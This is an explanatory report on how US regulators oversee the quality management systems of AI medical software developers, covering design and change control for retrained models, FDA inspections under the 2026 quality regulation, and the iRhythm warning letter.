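# Quality management systems in the regulation of AI medical device developers

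## How medical software is reviewed and what a quality management system is

Software that diagnoses or treats disease falls under the same body of law as pacemakers and syringes, and regulators examine both the product and its developer. In a product review, reviewers study the evidence for one device before the company may sell it. In a developer assessment, they study how the company designs, tests, releases and repairs its devices, and whether its records show that it follows its own procedures. The company's procedures, responsibilities and records make up its quality management system, or QMS. (The law calls the company a "manufacturer" even when it makes only software. "Developer" means the same thing and fits better.) In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does most of both kinds of work. In the European Union, much of it is done by notified bodies, which are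 private organizations designated by governments.

Suppose a small company sells a program that checks chest X-rays for signs of a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). It flags images with these signs so that a radiologist will open them early. Hospitals mostly like version 1.0, but three complain that it misses small collapses. The company trains the program's AI model on more X-rays and gets version 1.1 ready.

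A regulator can ask whether version 1.0 of a program catches enough collapsed lungs, with few enough false alarms, to be worth using. It can also ask whether the company can be trusted to make version 1.1. The answer to one question can be yes and the other no, because excellent test results for version 1.0 describe a model the company is about to replace, and a company with good procedures may still build a program that misses too many collapsed lungs.

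The company is fictional, but its product closely resembles a real one. In July, FDA (2026) cleared CXRDetectAI, a program from the Texas company NeurocareAI that flags suspected collapsed lungs and pleural effusions (fluid around the lung). NeurocareAI ran it on 839 stored X-rays for which three radiologists had established the correct readings. The program flagged a collapsed lung in 97.4% of the 190 images that showed one (its sensitivity) and flagged no collapsed lung in 96.8% of the 649 that did not (its specificity). This is good evidence about one version of the program, but all of it comes from archived images and none from patients whose care the program affected.

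A hospital cannot, however, infer from the clearance that anyone at FDA has looked at how NeurocareAI makes its software. In the same letter, FDA warned NeurocareAI that clearance was not a finding that the device met the law's other requirements, which include the quality rules. FDA also explained, in a footnote to its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), that it generally does not assess compliance with the quality rules when it reviews the type of submission NeurocareAI filed.

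### When software is a medical device

Under US law a product is a device if, among other criteria, its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. Officials infer this intention from the maker's claims and the product's design and distribution, according to FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024). So the X-ray program is a device when the company sells it to emergency departments, but the same model would probably not be one if it were sold purely for teaching radiology students.

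Congress has also explicitly excluded some software, such as programs for hospital administration and wellness apps unrelated to disease. A narrower exclusion covers decision support, meaning software that offers recommendations to a health professional. To qualify, a program must work from medical information, support a professional's decisions about care, and let that professional check the basis for each recommendation instead of relying on it. It also must not analyze a medical image or a signal from a test or sensor. The X-ray program does analyze an image, so it remains a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued in January, makes this clear.

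Some low-risk products, such as apps that remind people with chronic illnesses about their care, may meet the legal definition of a device, but FDA has announced that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements for them. This policy is called enforcement discretion.

### Risk classes and the three US routes to market

FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices carry the least risk and need only meet general controls, which require the developer to register with FDA, list its products, follow the quality rules and label the products truthfully. Class II devices must also meet special controls written for their type of device. According to FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device*, class III devices sustain life, are implanted, or present a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury. CXRDetectAI is in class II.

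Most class II devices, and a few in class I, reach the market through a 510(k), named after a section of the device law. The developer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. NeurocareAI's predicate was Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, which had a sensitivity of 88.9% and a specificity of 90.5% for collapsed lungs in Lunit's own testing. The two companies used different sets of X-rays, so the figures do not establish that the newer program is better, but a 510(k) does not require proof of that.

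A new kind of device with low to moderate risk has no predicate, so its developer files a De Novo request. If FDA grants the request, it creates a new category with its own controls, and later products can use the device as a predicate. CXRDetectAI's category began this way in 2018, with a program that alerted stroke specialists to suspected blockages in brain arteries.

Class III devices need premarket approval (PMA), the most demanding route. The developer has to supply valid scientific evidence that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective, and showing that it resembles an older product is not enough. FDA ordinarily inspects the company before it approves a PMA but normally does not for a 510(k), so the great majority of AI devices go on sale without such an inspection.

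### Version 1.1 inside the quality management system

The US quality rules of 1978 dealt mainly with production. Congress authorized FDA to regulate design as well in 1990, and the resulting design controls took effect in June 1997, according to the history in FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026). This change was important for software because copying a program is easy and rarely introduces errors, so almost all software defects are design defects. Since February 2, 2026, the US regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for medical device quality management systems, which also covers design.

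Design control for version 1.1 starts when the company turns the complaint "it misses small collapses" into a requirement it can test. The requirement might be that version 1.1 shall flag at least 90% of collapses smaller than 3 centimeters and keep its overall specificity at 95% or more. In ISO 13485 this is a design input, and all later design work has to trace back to it.

The company then opens its risk file, which records what could go wrong and what the company has done about it. Version 1.1 will flag more images. If too many flags are false, radiologists may stop heeding them, or a real emergency may wait in the queue behind false ones. A radiologist might also assume that an unflagged image is normal. The company rates each harm by its severity and probability, and where the risk is too high it makes a change, preferably to the design. NeurocareAI's product, CXRDetectAI, has such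 controls. It never removes an image from the reading queue, and it marks unflagged images "routine", which is a safer word than "normal".

At a design review, the engineers, a radiologist and the quality manager go through the plan and the risk file, and someone writes down what they decided and what is unresolved. They may send the work back, for example if the radiologist points out that the extra training images all come from one hospital.

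Testing has two parts, verification and validation. Verification checks whether the program meets its written requirements, such as reading every image format that customers send, returning an answer in time, and giving the same result on the hospital's server as in the cloud. Validation checks whether the finished device serves its intended use for the people who will use it. AI engineers often use "validation" to mean tuning a model during training, and FDA asked developers in its draft guidance to avoid that usage in submissions.

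Validation of version 1.1 depends heavily on the number of hard cases in the test set. NeurocareAI's 839 X-rays included only 23 small collapses. The program caught 21 of them (91.3%), but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 72.0% to 98.9%. A company making a new version specifically for small collapses would need many more of them in its test set.

An authorized person then signs a release record, which lists what is in the version, the tests it passed, the known defects that remain and who approved it. The company must also decide whether version 1.1 needs a new 510(k). Broadly, it does if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it makes a major change to the intended use. The company makes that judgment itself and keeps its reasoning on file. It may have cleared the change with FDA in advance under a predetermined change control plan, the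 subject of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In the CXRDetectAI letter, FDA reminded NeurocareAI that the quality regulation requires it to review, approve and document every change to design or production, including those that need no submission.

Once version 1.1 is in use, a hospital complains that the program missed a large collapse. The company logs the complaint, finds out which version was running, and decides whether the event is serious enough that it must notify FDA. If hospitals need a correction, the company sends an update or a warning, which may legally be a recall even though no physical product is returned.

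Corrective and preventive action, or CAPA, exists because fixing the one hospital's problem is not enough. Suppose the company finds that the hospital had bought a new X-ray machine whose images have unusual contrast, and that the training set contained none like them. A patch for that hospital is a correction. Corrective action addresses the cause, for example by changing the release procedure so that the company tests each version on every make of machine its customers own. Preventive action addresses problems that have not happened yet, perhaps by finding out which other customers are about to replace their machines. Some months later the company has to check whether these actions worked. A CAPA file closed without this check is one of the easier faults for an outside inspector to spot.

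Two further procedures check the quality system itself. In an internal audit, staff who did not work on version 1.1 try to trace its records from complaint to requirement to test to signature. In a management review, the company's leaders go over complaints, audit findings and open CAPAs at set intervals and decide what to spend money on. FDA investigators used to have no routine access to the reports of either procedure. Under the 2026 regulation they can read them, according to the FAQ in FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026).

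### What the three standards add

ISO 13485 covers the whole company, from training and purchasing to complaints and corrective and preventive action (CAPA). It applies to makers of surgical gloves as well as software developers, and it contains very little about how to write code.

ISO 14971 describes how to produce the risk file. It defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. A developer identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and keeps updating the analysis with what it learns after release. The 2026 US regulation specifically requires risk management, but FDA does not oblige companies to use ISO 14971, though most do.

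IEC 62304 covers the software life cycle. It sorts software into safety classes A, B and C by the harm it could contribute to, and higher classes require more work. Class C software, which could contribute to death or serious injury, needs a detailed design for each unit of code. The standard also treats maintenance as a separate process, with rules for analyzing each problem report and change request. Its configuration management rules require developers to be able to identify every component of a released version, including outside libraries that lack proper development records.

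IEC 62304, published in 2006 and amended in 2015, was written for conventional code. A newer supplement, AAMI CR34971, applies the risk management standard ISO 14971 to machine learning, and FDA recommends it in its draft guidance.

### What changes when the program contains a trained model

In conventional software, a programmer can point to the line that produces a given behavior. The X-ray program's behavior comes mostly from its weights, the millions of numbers set by training on data. The training images and their labels are therefore components of the device and need the same control as code. If a radiologist notices that earlier readers marked 400 skin folds as collapsed lungs, a common mistake, and corrects the labels, the next round of training will produce a different program even though no code has changed. Unless the company recorded the relabeling, nobody will later be able to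 explain the difference.

In the draft guidance, FDA proposed that submissions describe where and when the developer collected its data, who labeled the images and how they resolved disagreements, and how the developer tracks data set versions. The agency also wants the test data kept from the people who build the model and, in general, drawn from hospitals that supplied no training data. It suggested that three geographically diverse US sites might be an appropriate minimum for clinical validation. The draft is not yet binding, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that finishing it was among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

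Retraining is a design change whose effects are hard to predict. A programmer who edits one function can usually tell which parts of the program the edit might affect, but retraining can change every weight at once. Version 1.1 may therefore catch more small collapses but do worse on images from portable machines. Developers can discover this only by testing, not by reading the weights, and the tests have to include the cases that version 1.0 handled well.

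If a developer sees the test results, adjusts the model and runs the same test set again, the set gradually turns into training data and the scores start to overstate the program's performance. FDA therefore asks which version of the model the developer tested, how that version differs from the released one, and whether anyone adjusted the model in light of the test data.

The model in the example stays fixed between releases. Some models could in principle keep learning from patient data during use, but as of November 2024 FDA had not authorized any such device.

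A fixed model can still get worse, because the world supplying its images moves. FDA calls this data drift. NeurocareAI's results give an idea of the mechanism. For pleural effusion, CXRDetectAI had a specificity of 97.9% on images from Samsung machines and 81.0% on images from Fujifilm machines, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. The company blames the way Fujifilm's machines render certain features of the image. A hospital that replaced its Samsung equipment with Fujifilm would, on those figures, go from about 2 false alarms per 100 patients without an effusion to about 19, with the software unchanged. (The company measured both figures at one time, so they say nothing about how often such shifts occur in practice.)

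A change in patients can have a similar effect. In NeurocareAI's test set, 23% of the X-rays showed a collapsed lung, and at the measured accuracy about nine flags in ten were correct. If the program were used in a clinic where only 2% of X-rays showed one, roughly six flags in ten would be false, even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

Complaints are a poor way to detect this sort of decline, so a developer that wants to know about it has to measure the software's performance. Radiologists notice false flags, but an image with a missed collapse looks like any other unflagged image until someone reads it, and by then few people will think to report the software.

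### What a usable version record contains

Most of these problems depend on whether the company can say exactly what was running at any hospital on any past date. Its version policy should define what counts as a new version, how the company identifies versions, and who may release one. A retrained model clearly counts. A new flagging threshold should count too, because the model only gives each X-ray a score and the threshold determines which X-rays are flagged. For version 1.1 of the invented program, the record might look like this.

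| Item | Entry for version 1.1 | Use later on |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Exact revision of the source code and outside libraries | Rebuilding the program |
| Weights | Digital fingerprint of the weights file | Confirming which model a hospital ran |
| Training data | Set 7: 61,000 X-rays, 9,000 of them new | Checking whether a type of machine or patient was missing |
| Labels | Label set 7b, with 400 skin folds corrected | Explaining a change in behavior |
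| Threshold | Flag at 0.52 or above (version 1.0: 0.60) | Separating a model fault from a setting |
| Test results | Small collapses caught: 92% (version 1.0: 81%). Specificity: 95.3% (96.4%) | Comparing the next version |
| Difference between tested and released version | None | Showing that the results apply |
| Approval | Names, date, reasoning on whether a new 510(k) was necessary | Inspection |

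If a patient dies in March after the program missed a collapsed lung, the company can use such a record to run the same X-ray through the same model at the same threshold and see whether it misses the collapse again. It can then run the X-ray through version 1.0 to learn whether the retraining caused the miss. The company could not run either test if it had kept only the source code.

### Four points of comparison

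Systems for overseeing developers differ in whom or what the assessors examine, who the assessors are, when they do the assessment, and what must happen when the software changes. The United States handles the X-ray program as follows.

| | Product review by 510(k) | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Version 1.0 and the evidence for it | The company's quality management system |
| Assessor | FDA reviewers, working from documents | FDA investigators, with legal powers to see records |
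| Timing | Before the first sale | Usually after sales begin, on a schedule that depends on risk |
| When version 1.1 is ready | New submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | No step at the time; investigators may ask for the record on a later visit |

If the company concludes that version 1.1 needs no new submission, its own change control is the only check on the retrained model before hospitals start using it. An investigator may disagree with that conclusion, possibly years later.

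## FDA inspections under the 2026 quality regulation

Since February 2, 2026, FDA investigators have applied the Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR), which replaced requirements dating from 1996. The regulation is short because it incorporates by reference the 2016 edition of ISO 13485, which contains most of the requirements. FDA explained in the final rule, *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), that it adopted the standard to align US requirements with those of regulators in other countries. Incorporation gives the standard the force of law, so a developer that ignores an applicable clause now violates a federal regulation.

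The rule refers only to the 2016 edition, so if ISO revises the standard, that edition will still bind US developers until FDA amends its regulation. A revision is unlikely soon, because ISO has confirmed the current edition until at least April 2030, according to FDA officials in a December 2025 webinar for companies.

### What FDA added to ISO 13485

FDA kept some requirements that ISO 13485 lacks or leaves vague. When a company investigates a complaint, its record must include the device's identifier, the complainant's name and contact details, what went wrong, what the company did about it, and any reply. Companies must check labels for accuracy before release. They must also follow four older FDA regulations on reporting injuries and malfunctions, reporting recalls, tracking certain devices such as some implants, and assigning unique device identifiers. Where the standard conflicts with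 US law, US law prevails.

Two provisions concern software directly. First, FDA's definition of a "batch or lot" allows it to be a single software version, and a company must record the unique identifier for every device or batch. Second, most class I devices are exempt from the design requirements, but those "automated with computer software" are not, so even a low-risk program generally needs design records.

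Any failure to comply with the regulation makes the device legally "adulterated", even if the software works perfectly. FDA can therefore act on a fault in the company's procedures without showing that the fault harmed a patient.

Many developers that sell abroad already hold an ISO 13485 certificate from an outside auditor, but the certificate does not exempt them from FDA inspection. FDA neither requires nor issues such certificates, and an auditor who checks only the international standard has no reason to check the requirements FDA adds to it. Certification auditors visit every year on a three-year plan to check that a company conforms to the standard. FDA selects companies for inspection based on risk factors, and its investigators look for violations of law. The agency does accept outside audits in place of its routine inspections under one arrangement, the Medical Device Single Audit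 Program (MDSAP), which it runs with other regulators.

### How FDA chooses companies

Investigators get their instructions from Compliance Program 7382.850, FDA's *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026). The agency posts this 78-page manual for transparency but considers it an internal procedure that does not bind FDA or the public. It replaced the Quality System Inspection Technique (QSIT), which divided a company's quality system into management, design, corrective and preventive action, and production. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, FDA released the new manual on January 30, three days before it took effect.

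The manual gives top priority to inspections that FDA needs before it can approve a class III device. Follow-ups to earlier enforcement and visits prompted by a specific concern come next, followed by makers of class III devices that FDA has never inspected, and then makers of high-risk devices. The high-risk category includes implants and life-sustaining devices, but also devices with frequent recalls or injury reports and devices new to the market, including those with a recent 510(k) clearance. The fictional X-ray company and NeurocareAI would both qualify because their devices are new to the market. FDA does not routinely inspect makers of class I devices.

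How soon the investigator arrives is harder to say. The law used to call for an inspection of every maker of class II and III devices at least once every two years. Congress replaced that interval with a risk-based schedule in 2017, and the manual sets no maximum gap between visits to a company with a 510(k) product. (It does set a date for class III devices, whose makers can expect a visit roughly eight to twelve months after approval.)

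Keisha Thomas, the associate director for compliance and quality at FDA's device center, told a conference in June that outside auditors perform three times as many MDSAP audits each year as FDA performs inspections (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Risk management systems should be constantly evolving, FDA official says*). This ratio does not show what share of developers gets either kind of visit, but it does show that FDA's own investigators now do the smaller part of the routine work. A class II developer that stays out of MDSAP and attracts few complaints could sell its software for years before FDA looks at its change control.

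A 2022 law also lets FDA demand a device maker's records before an inspection or instead of one. This power seems well suited to software developers, whose design histories, test results and complaint logs are all digital files. FDA does not count this remote review of records as an inspection, but it can use the records to decide whom to inspect and what to ask.

### From the risk file to the records

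Suppose FDA sends an investigator to the X-ray company for the first time. Before arriving, she reads the injury reports and recall notices the company has filed and any complaints FDA has received about it. On arrival, she hands over Form 482, the notice of inspection. If the company refuses her entry or delays the inspection, that alone makes its devices adulterated.

Early on, the investigator asks for the risk file, because the manual directs investigators to identify how a product could hurt patients and use that to choose what to examine. One entry is the risk that the software will miss collapsed lungs on images from unfamiliar X-ray machines. The company's stated control is to test every version on every make of machine its customers own. She then asks for the test records for version 1.1, which cover three makes, and the customer list, which shows four. Next she checks the complaint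 log for reports from hospitals with the fourth make, and the minutes of the last management review to see whether anyone raised the gap.

Companies can use internal audits to rehearse for an FDA inspection. At a town hall that FDA (2026) held on April 1, Tonya Wilbon of the device center suggested that internal auditors start from a known risk to patients and follow its controls through each process those controls affect.

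She also confirmed that investigators no longer use a statistical sampling plan to pick records. They choose by risk, using experience and professional knowledge. This probably makes inspections more focused, but also more dependent on the individual investigator. An investigator who knows machine learning will ask who corrected the training labels and whether anyone reused the test set, while one who mainly knows catheters may not. The manual allows specialists from the device center to join the inspection team and gives investigators an address for software questions, but it has no separate instructions for AI devices.

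### The six areas and the two models

The manual divides the quality regulation into six areas, which together contain 54 elements. Each element is a topic, such as complaint handling, tied to particular clauses of ISO 13485. The type of inspection determines how many elements an investigator must cover.

Under Model 1, the investigator chooses at least one element to cover from each area. This model applies to most visits, including routine returns to a company with an acceptable record, follow-ups after enforcement, and inspections prompted by a complaint. Model 2 applies to first inspections and to those before a class III approval. For these, FDA lists 23 of the 54 elements as a minimum, one of which matters only for sterile products. *Understanding FDA's Risk-Based Inspection Model Under QMSR* (Mullen and Baumhardt, 2026) described Model 2 as covering all applicable elements, which is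 more than FDA's list requires.

Here is what Model 2 might involve at the X-ray company.

| Area | Elements in the manual | Minimum under Model 2 | Records the investigator might request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change control | 4 | 1 | The decision to retrain, the assessment of its risks, the reasoning on a new 510(k) |
| Design and development | 12 | 7 | The requirement for small collapses, test plans and results, design review minutes |
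| Management oversight | 14 | 3 | Management review minutes, the product's specifications, plans for managing risk |
| Measurement, analysis and improvement | 10 | 7 | Complaints, analysis of missed collapses, internal audits, corrective actions |
| Outsourcing and purchasing | 3 | 1 | Contracts with and checks on the image-labeling firm and the cloud host |
| Production and service provision | 11 | 4 | How the company builds and installs a release, and which hospital runs which version |

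The investigator also covers the four older FDA regulations on nearly every visit. Tracking would not be covered for this company, because that regulation applies only where FDA has ordered it. The rule on recalls would matter more. A developer must report a correction that reduces a risk to health and keep a record of the corrections it decided not to report. If the company had sent one hospital a patch after a missed collapse without telling FDA, the investigator would ask to see its reasons for not reporting it.

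Under Model 1 the minimum falls to six elements. An investigator could satisfy the change control requirement by reviewing how the company handles supplier changes, without opening the file on the retrained model. This is less likely than it sounds, because FDA officials said at the town hall that they expect investigators to go beyond the minimum routinely, and because every inspection includes a check that the company has assessed whether its changes affect the product's marketing authorization. For version 1.1, that assessment is the decision not to file a new 510(k).

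### Validation and change control for a software developer

Several elements do not apply to a company that makes only software, because it has nothing to sterilize and no clean room. Most of the remaining elements concern design and change.

The names of two elements could mislead a developer. The clauses behind "software changes" deal with the software a company uses to run its quality system, production and measurements, so an update to its complaint-logging tool would belong there. A new version of the product, such as version 1.1, falls under "product and process changes", as does the retraining. This is the only change control element that Model 2 requires.

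"Design and development software validation" is also compulsory under Model 2. The manual ties it to the same clause of ISO 13485 as the validation of any other device and sets no criterion for how much validation a trained model needs, such as a minimum number of hard cases. The investigator has to judge this from the standard, the company's own plan and the risk file.

FDA tells investigators not to list observations about the adequacy, safety or efficacy of a particular design. If an AI device gives too many false alarms on images from portable machines, an investigator cannot cite the false alarms, but she can cite the company for skipping a test that its own procedure required, or for logging complaints about portable machines and never analyzing them. This limit keeps an inspection from becoming a second product review by people without the reviewers' training. It also means that a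 developer with modest standards and tidy records may do better in an inspection than one with ambitious procedures that it does not always follow.

FDA can inspect design records only after a developer has made the device or taken a step that commits it to the device, such as filing a 510(k) or submitting a clinical study plan to an ethics board. Changing a device already on the market counts as such a step, so FDA can inspect the design records for an update before hospitals receive it. In its manual, FDA also asks investigators to consider the cybersecurity duties that apply to connected devices, and to check the company's website and social media for claims that go beyond what FDA cleared.

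### Form 483, classifications and warning letters

If the investigator finds significant violations, they list them on Form 483, with the most serious first, and give the form to the company at the end of the inspection. The form lists one investigator's observations and precedes any agency decision. On every device inspection, it includes a statement that the list is not exhaustive and that the company must find any other violations through its own audits. The company should reply in writing within 15 business days, saying what it has corrected and when it will finish the remaining corrections.

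FDA then classifies the inspection in one of three ways. "No action indicated" means the investigator found nothing objectionable, or nothing important enough to pursue. "Voluntary action indicated" means the investigator found problems that do not warrant regulatory action, typically because they are unlikely to lead to defective devices. "Official action indicated" means the evidence supports regulatory action. The inspection office proposes this last classification, and the device center reviews the evidence, including recalls, the company's history and the quality of its reply.

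The X-ray company's missing test would probably lead to voluntary action if it were the only finding. It would look much worse if hospitals with the fourth make of machine had reported missed collapses and the company had done nothing. The manual's examples of findings that call for official action include releasing a change without adequately assessing its risk and failing to feed complaints back into the risk file. Under a separate rule, if a change appears to have needed a new 510(k) and the company never filed one, the proposed classification should be official action.

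A warning letter is FDA's main tool after that. It describes the violations and asks the company to correct them promptly, and the next inspection should check whether it has. Two software developers, iRhythm and Exer Labs, have received such letters. If companies correct their violations and then violate the rules again, FDA can ask for yearly certification by an outside expert for up to two years, with a signed statement from the chief executive. The agency can also order a recall, or ask a court to stop production or seize devices. It can fine a company for quality violations only if they were a significant or knowing departure from the rules or posed a risk to public health.

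How violations affect a pending application depends on the device's route to market. For a class III device, FDA can withhold approval until the company fixes serious violations that affect that device, often after a second inspection. Less serious violations lead to a letter but should not delay approval. The manual has no equivalent step for a 510(k). The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act generally bars FDA from withholding a 510(k) decision over quality violations, unless there is a substantial likelihood that they could present a serious risk to human health. So FDA could clear the X-ray company's version 2.0 while the company is still answering a warning letter about version 1.1.

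### The first months

FDA officials have presented the change as moderate. At the April town hall, they said that visits would run much as before, with tours, interviews and document requests, and that the threshold for taking action against a company had not changed. But investigators now examine all six areas in every inspection and rely on the risk file throughout.

By June, according to Thomas, the most common citations were for risk management, followed by corrective action, the risk-based approach to running the quality system, complaint handling and purchasing. Al-Faruque reports that she called it a little early to draw conclusions and said the agency was seeing the same citations as under the old regulation, in a different order. The order may have changed partly because investigators who start from the risk file will find more faults in it. The fault Thomas described is that companies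 have risk files and procedures but do not apply them across the whole quality system.

FDA now treats corrective action and preventive action as separate requirements, as ISO 13485 does. "You won't hear us say CAPA too much anymore," Thomas said. The X-ray company would have to look for potential problems even if no hospital had ever complained.

Companies enrolled in MDSAP may see investigators as well, Thomas said, if their complaints, injury reports or recalls rise.

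### Access to internal audits

Investigators can now see supplier audits as well as internal audits and management reviews, including reports from before February 2026. The old exception for these records was meant to encourage candor. Officials expect investigators to review the audit and management review processes on first inspections and on those before a class III approval. On other visits, it depends on where the inspection leads. Thomas gave the example that after a recall caused by a design fault, an investigator might reasonably ask how the company had been auditing its design work.

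The case for FDA access to audit reports is strong. Complaints show which problems reached customers, while an audit report shows what the company already knew and when. FDA also argues that access adds no burden because companies already have to give these documents to other regulators. That argument holds for developers that sell abroad, but it is weaker for a small American software company with no foreign customers and no certificate, whose audits nobody outside the company has read.

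Mullen and Baumhardt wonder whether companies will respond by putting less detail in their audits. For example, an auditor at the X-ray company who discovers that nobody tested version 1.1 on the fourth make of machine could write only that "test coverage could be strengthened". Such vague wording makes the problem harder for an FDA investigator to identify. It also makes the problem harder for the company's own managers to fix, which is worse because years may pass between FDA visits and the internal audit is supposed to catch problems in the meantime.

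Some features of the system encourage candor instead. The device center considers prompt and thorough correction when it decides how to respond, so a blunt finding with a completed fix should help a company. Vagueness also carries risk. Internal audits are a compulsory element under Model 2, and a series of bland audit reports alongside many complaints would suggest that the audits do not work. Companies are therefore most tempted to be vague about problems they do not intend to fix soon, which are the ones their managers most need to see described plainly.

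FDA could have made its intentions clearer. Under an older policy guide, the agency does not review or copy internal audit reports in routine inspections. Ropes & Gray found that this guide was still on FDA's website the day after the new regulation took effect, with only a pointer to the new rule. The manual gives companies credit for correcting problems, but it does not tell investigators to treat a problem more leniently because the company found and documented it itself.

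## Two inspected software developers, iRhythm and Exer Labs

FDA inspected iRhythm in 2022 and Exer Labs in 2024 under the old quality regulation. iRhythm had a cleared device and detailed procedures that it did not always follow. Exer Labs had no clearance and hardly any procedures.

### A heart monitor with a limit on alerts

iRhythm Technologies, based in San Francisco, makes adhesive patches that record a patient's heartbeat for up to 14 days. Its software, ZEUS, analyzes the recordings, and the analysis platform uses deep learning, according to iRhythm's *Form 10-K*, the company's annual report for 2025. One model, the Zio AT, also sends alerts during wear. When the patient reports a symptom or the system detects an abnormal rhythm, it transmits that part of the recording to a monitoring center, whose staff can notify the physician. FDA cleared the system in 2017, MassDevice reported.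 The clearance covered patients outside critical care, who did not need real-time monitoring.

Investigators spent almost three weeks at iRhythm's plant in Cypress, California, in the summer of 2022. FDA set out their findings the following May in a warning letter, *iRhythm Technologies, Inc* (2023).

The most serious finding concerned a limit on alerts that iRhythm had built into the device. Each patch could send up to 100 alerts triggered by the patient and 500 triggered by the software. After it reached either limit, it sent no more alerts of that type, so the physician would learn of a later arrhythmia only from the final report. The instructions did not mention the limit to physicians or patients. A small, unexplained notice appeared on a patient's report as the patch neared the limit.

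iRhythm replied that it notified the physician at that point and offered a replacement patch. FDA answered that physicians need to know about the limit beforehand to use the device properly. iRhythm also proposed to send a new patch straight to the patient if it could not reach the physician, but the patient would still not have known what to do with it.

The design assumed that patches would rarely reach the limit, but complaints going back to at least 2019 showed that they were reaching it more often. The complaints included two deaths, though FDA did not conclude in the letter that the limit caused either one. They also included significant arrhythmias that iRhythm had not reported to physicians. iRhythm's own procedure listed bad trends and critical complaints as reasons to open a CAPA, but the company did not open one until after the inspection.

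iRhythm defended itself by calling the limit a design limitation, which in its view was not a nonconformance, meaning a failure to meet requirements. FDA's reply was that a limit becomes a nonconformance when devices hit it more often than expected. FDA has the better of this argument. If a company accepts a limit because patches will rarely reach it, the decision is only as good as the word "rarely", and the complaints were the best evidence on that.

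### Locked recordings and late reports

iRhythm had known since 2017 of another way in which alerts could fail. If a patient's registration was incomplete, ZEUS collected the recording but nobody could read it. Investigators confirmed 39 cases, and some of the locked data included arrhythmias that called for notifying a physician. iRhythm explained that Medicare's billing rules required the registration details. That may be a reason not to bill for a recording, but it does not explain why the clinical staff could not look at it.

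After the inspection, iRhythm evaluated the health hazard from this problem and rated the risk low. FDA recalculated the risk as medium, a rating that would have required iRhythm to update its risk documentation under its own procedure.

iRhythm also had to report deaths and serious injuries to FDA within 30 days of learning of them if the device might have contributed. It learned of two patients' deaths on October 25, 2021, but FDA did not receive the reports until September and December 2022, after investigators had visited the plant. Some complaints never reached the people who decide what to report because iRhythm did not treat automatically generated service tickets as problems.

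The company then went back through 999,328 complaints from March 2019 to August 2022 and filed 13 reports, about one for every 77,000 complaints. FDA still identified two complaints about the transmission limit that the search should have caught. No investigator could find 13 such cases by reading files for three weeks. The investigators instead noticed that the company never reviewed a whole category of records, which is much easier to do.

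Inspectors also found that iRhythm reused circuit boards from returned transmitters without checking that it had erased the previous patient's data. Some devices shipped with old data, and a customer complained. FDA found iRhythm's response to this problem adequate. The company had switched to new boards until it could check that the data was erased.

### Changes that FDA reviewers never saw

In September 2019 iRhythm adjusted an algorithm to improve its performance on certain events. (FDA blacked out the details in the public letter.) iRhythm wrote in its summary of the change that it would not significantly affect any clinical outcome, and did not file a new 510(k). FDA disagreed, because a change to detection can cause missed or false arrhythmias, and held that iRhythm needed clinical data from patients to show that performance had not worsened.

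The fictional X-ray company faced the same decision with version 1.1, and its case shows the weakness of leaving that decision to the developer. The people who improved the algorithm had little reason to suspect that they had made it worse somewhere else. FDA also objected to iRhythm's changes to the hardware and its built-in software, and could not judge further changes from the information supplied.

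iRhythm had widened the device's use through its marketing too. Its website and other documents described "near real-time monitoring" and "high-risk patients", though FDA had cleared the system for people who did not need such monitoring. iRhythm offered to drop "high-risk" and to write "near real time cardiac event monitoring" instead. FDA rejected the new wording because it still implied that the device could give timely warning of life-threatening arrhythmias.

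| Finding at iRhythm | Duration before the July 2022 inspection | Who at FDA could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Patches reached the limit too often | At least two and a half years | Only investigators, from complaints |
| Instructions omitted the limit | Unclear | Reviewers, if the 2017 submission described the limit; otherwise investigators |
| Nobody could read unregistered patients' recordings | About five years | Investigators, from service tickets; reviewers only if they had asked about unregistered patients |
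| Algorithm change without a new 510(k) | Nearly three years | Only investigators, because iRhythm submitted nothing |
| Marketing for high-risk patients | Unclear | Anyone who compared the website with the clearance |
| Two deaths not reported | Eight months past the deadline | Only investigators |
| Old patient data on reused boards | Unclear | Only investigators |

Reviewers examined the system once, in 2017, and most of these problems arose or became visible later. FDA mentions no earlier inspection in the letter. If investigators visited Cypress between 2017 and 2022, they didn't catch the problems either.

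### What followed at iRhythm

The inspection led iRhythm to begin a recall on September 1, 2022, within three weeks of the investigators' departure. The recall was a labeling update that covered both the 100 and 500 alert limits and the delay in notifications until registration was complete, according to the entry *FDA recall Z-0183-2023*. FDA put it in class II, the middle of its three recall categories. Physicians therefore began to receive warnings nearly nine months before the warning letter, which did not itself restrict sales. In response to the letter, iRhythm promised to "work diligently" on FDA's concerns, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *IRhythm Receives FDA Warning Letter After Inspection* (2023).

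FDA later inspected two iRhythm sites and again found problems with corrective and preventive action, according to a September 2024 item in BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'Irhythm Technologies Inc.'*. The agency also thought the company should have reported cases of skin irritation from its device, and iRhythm apparently did not.

By late 2025 iRhythm had made its planned corrections and was undergoing an independent audit, according to *iRhythm at Wolfe Research*, a summary of an investor conference. The audit produced no material findings, but the warning letter was still open in April 2026, almost three years after FDA sent it (MarketBeat, 2026). iRhythm's annual report, filed that February, described its manufacturing facilities as certified to ISO 13485, but a hospital that checked only for the certificate would not have learned of the open letter.

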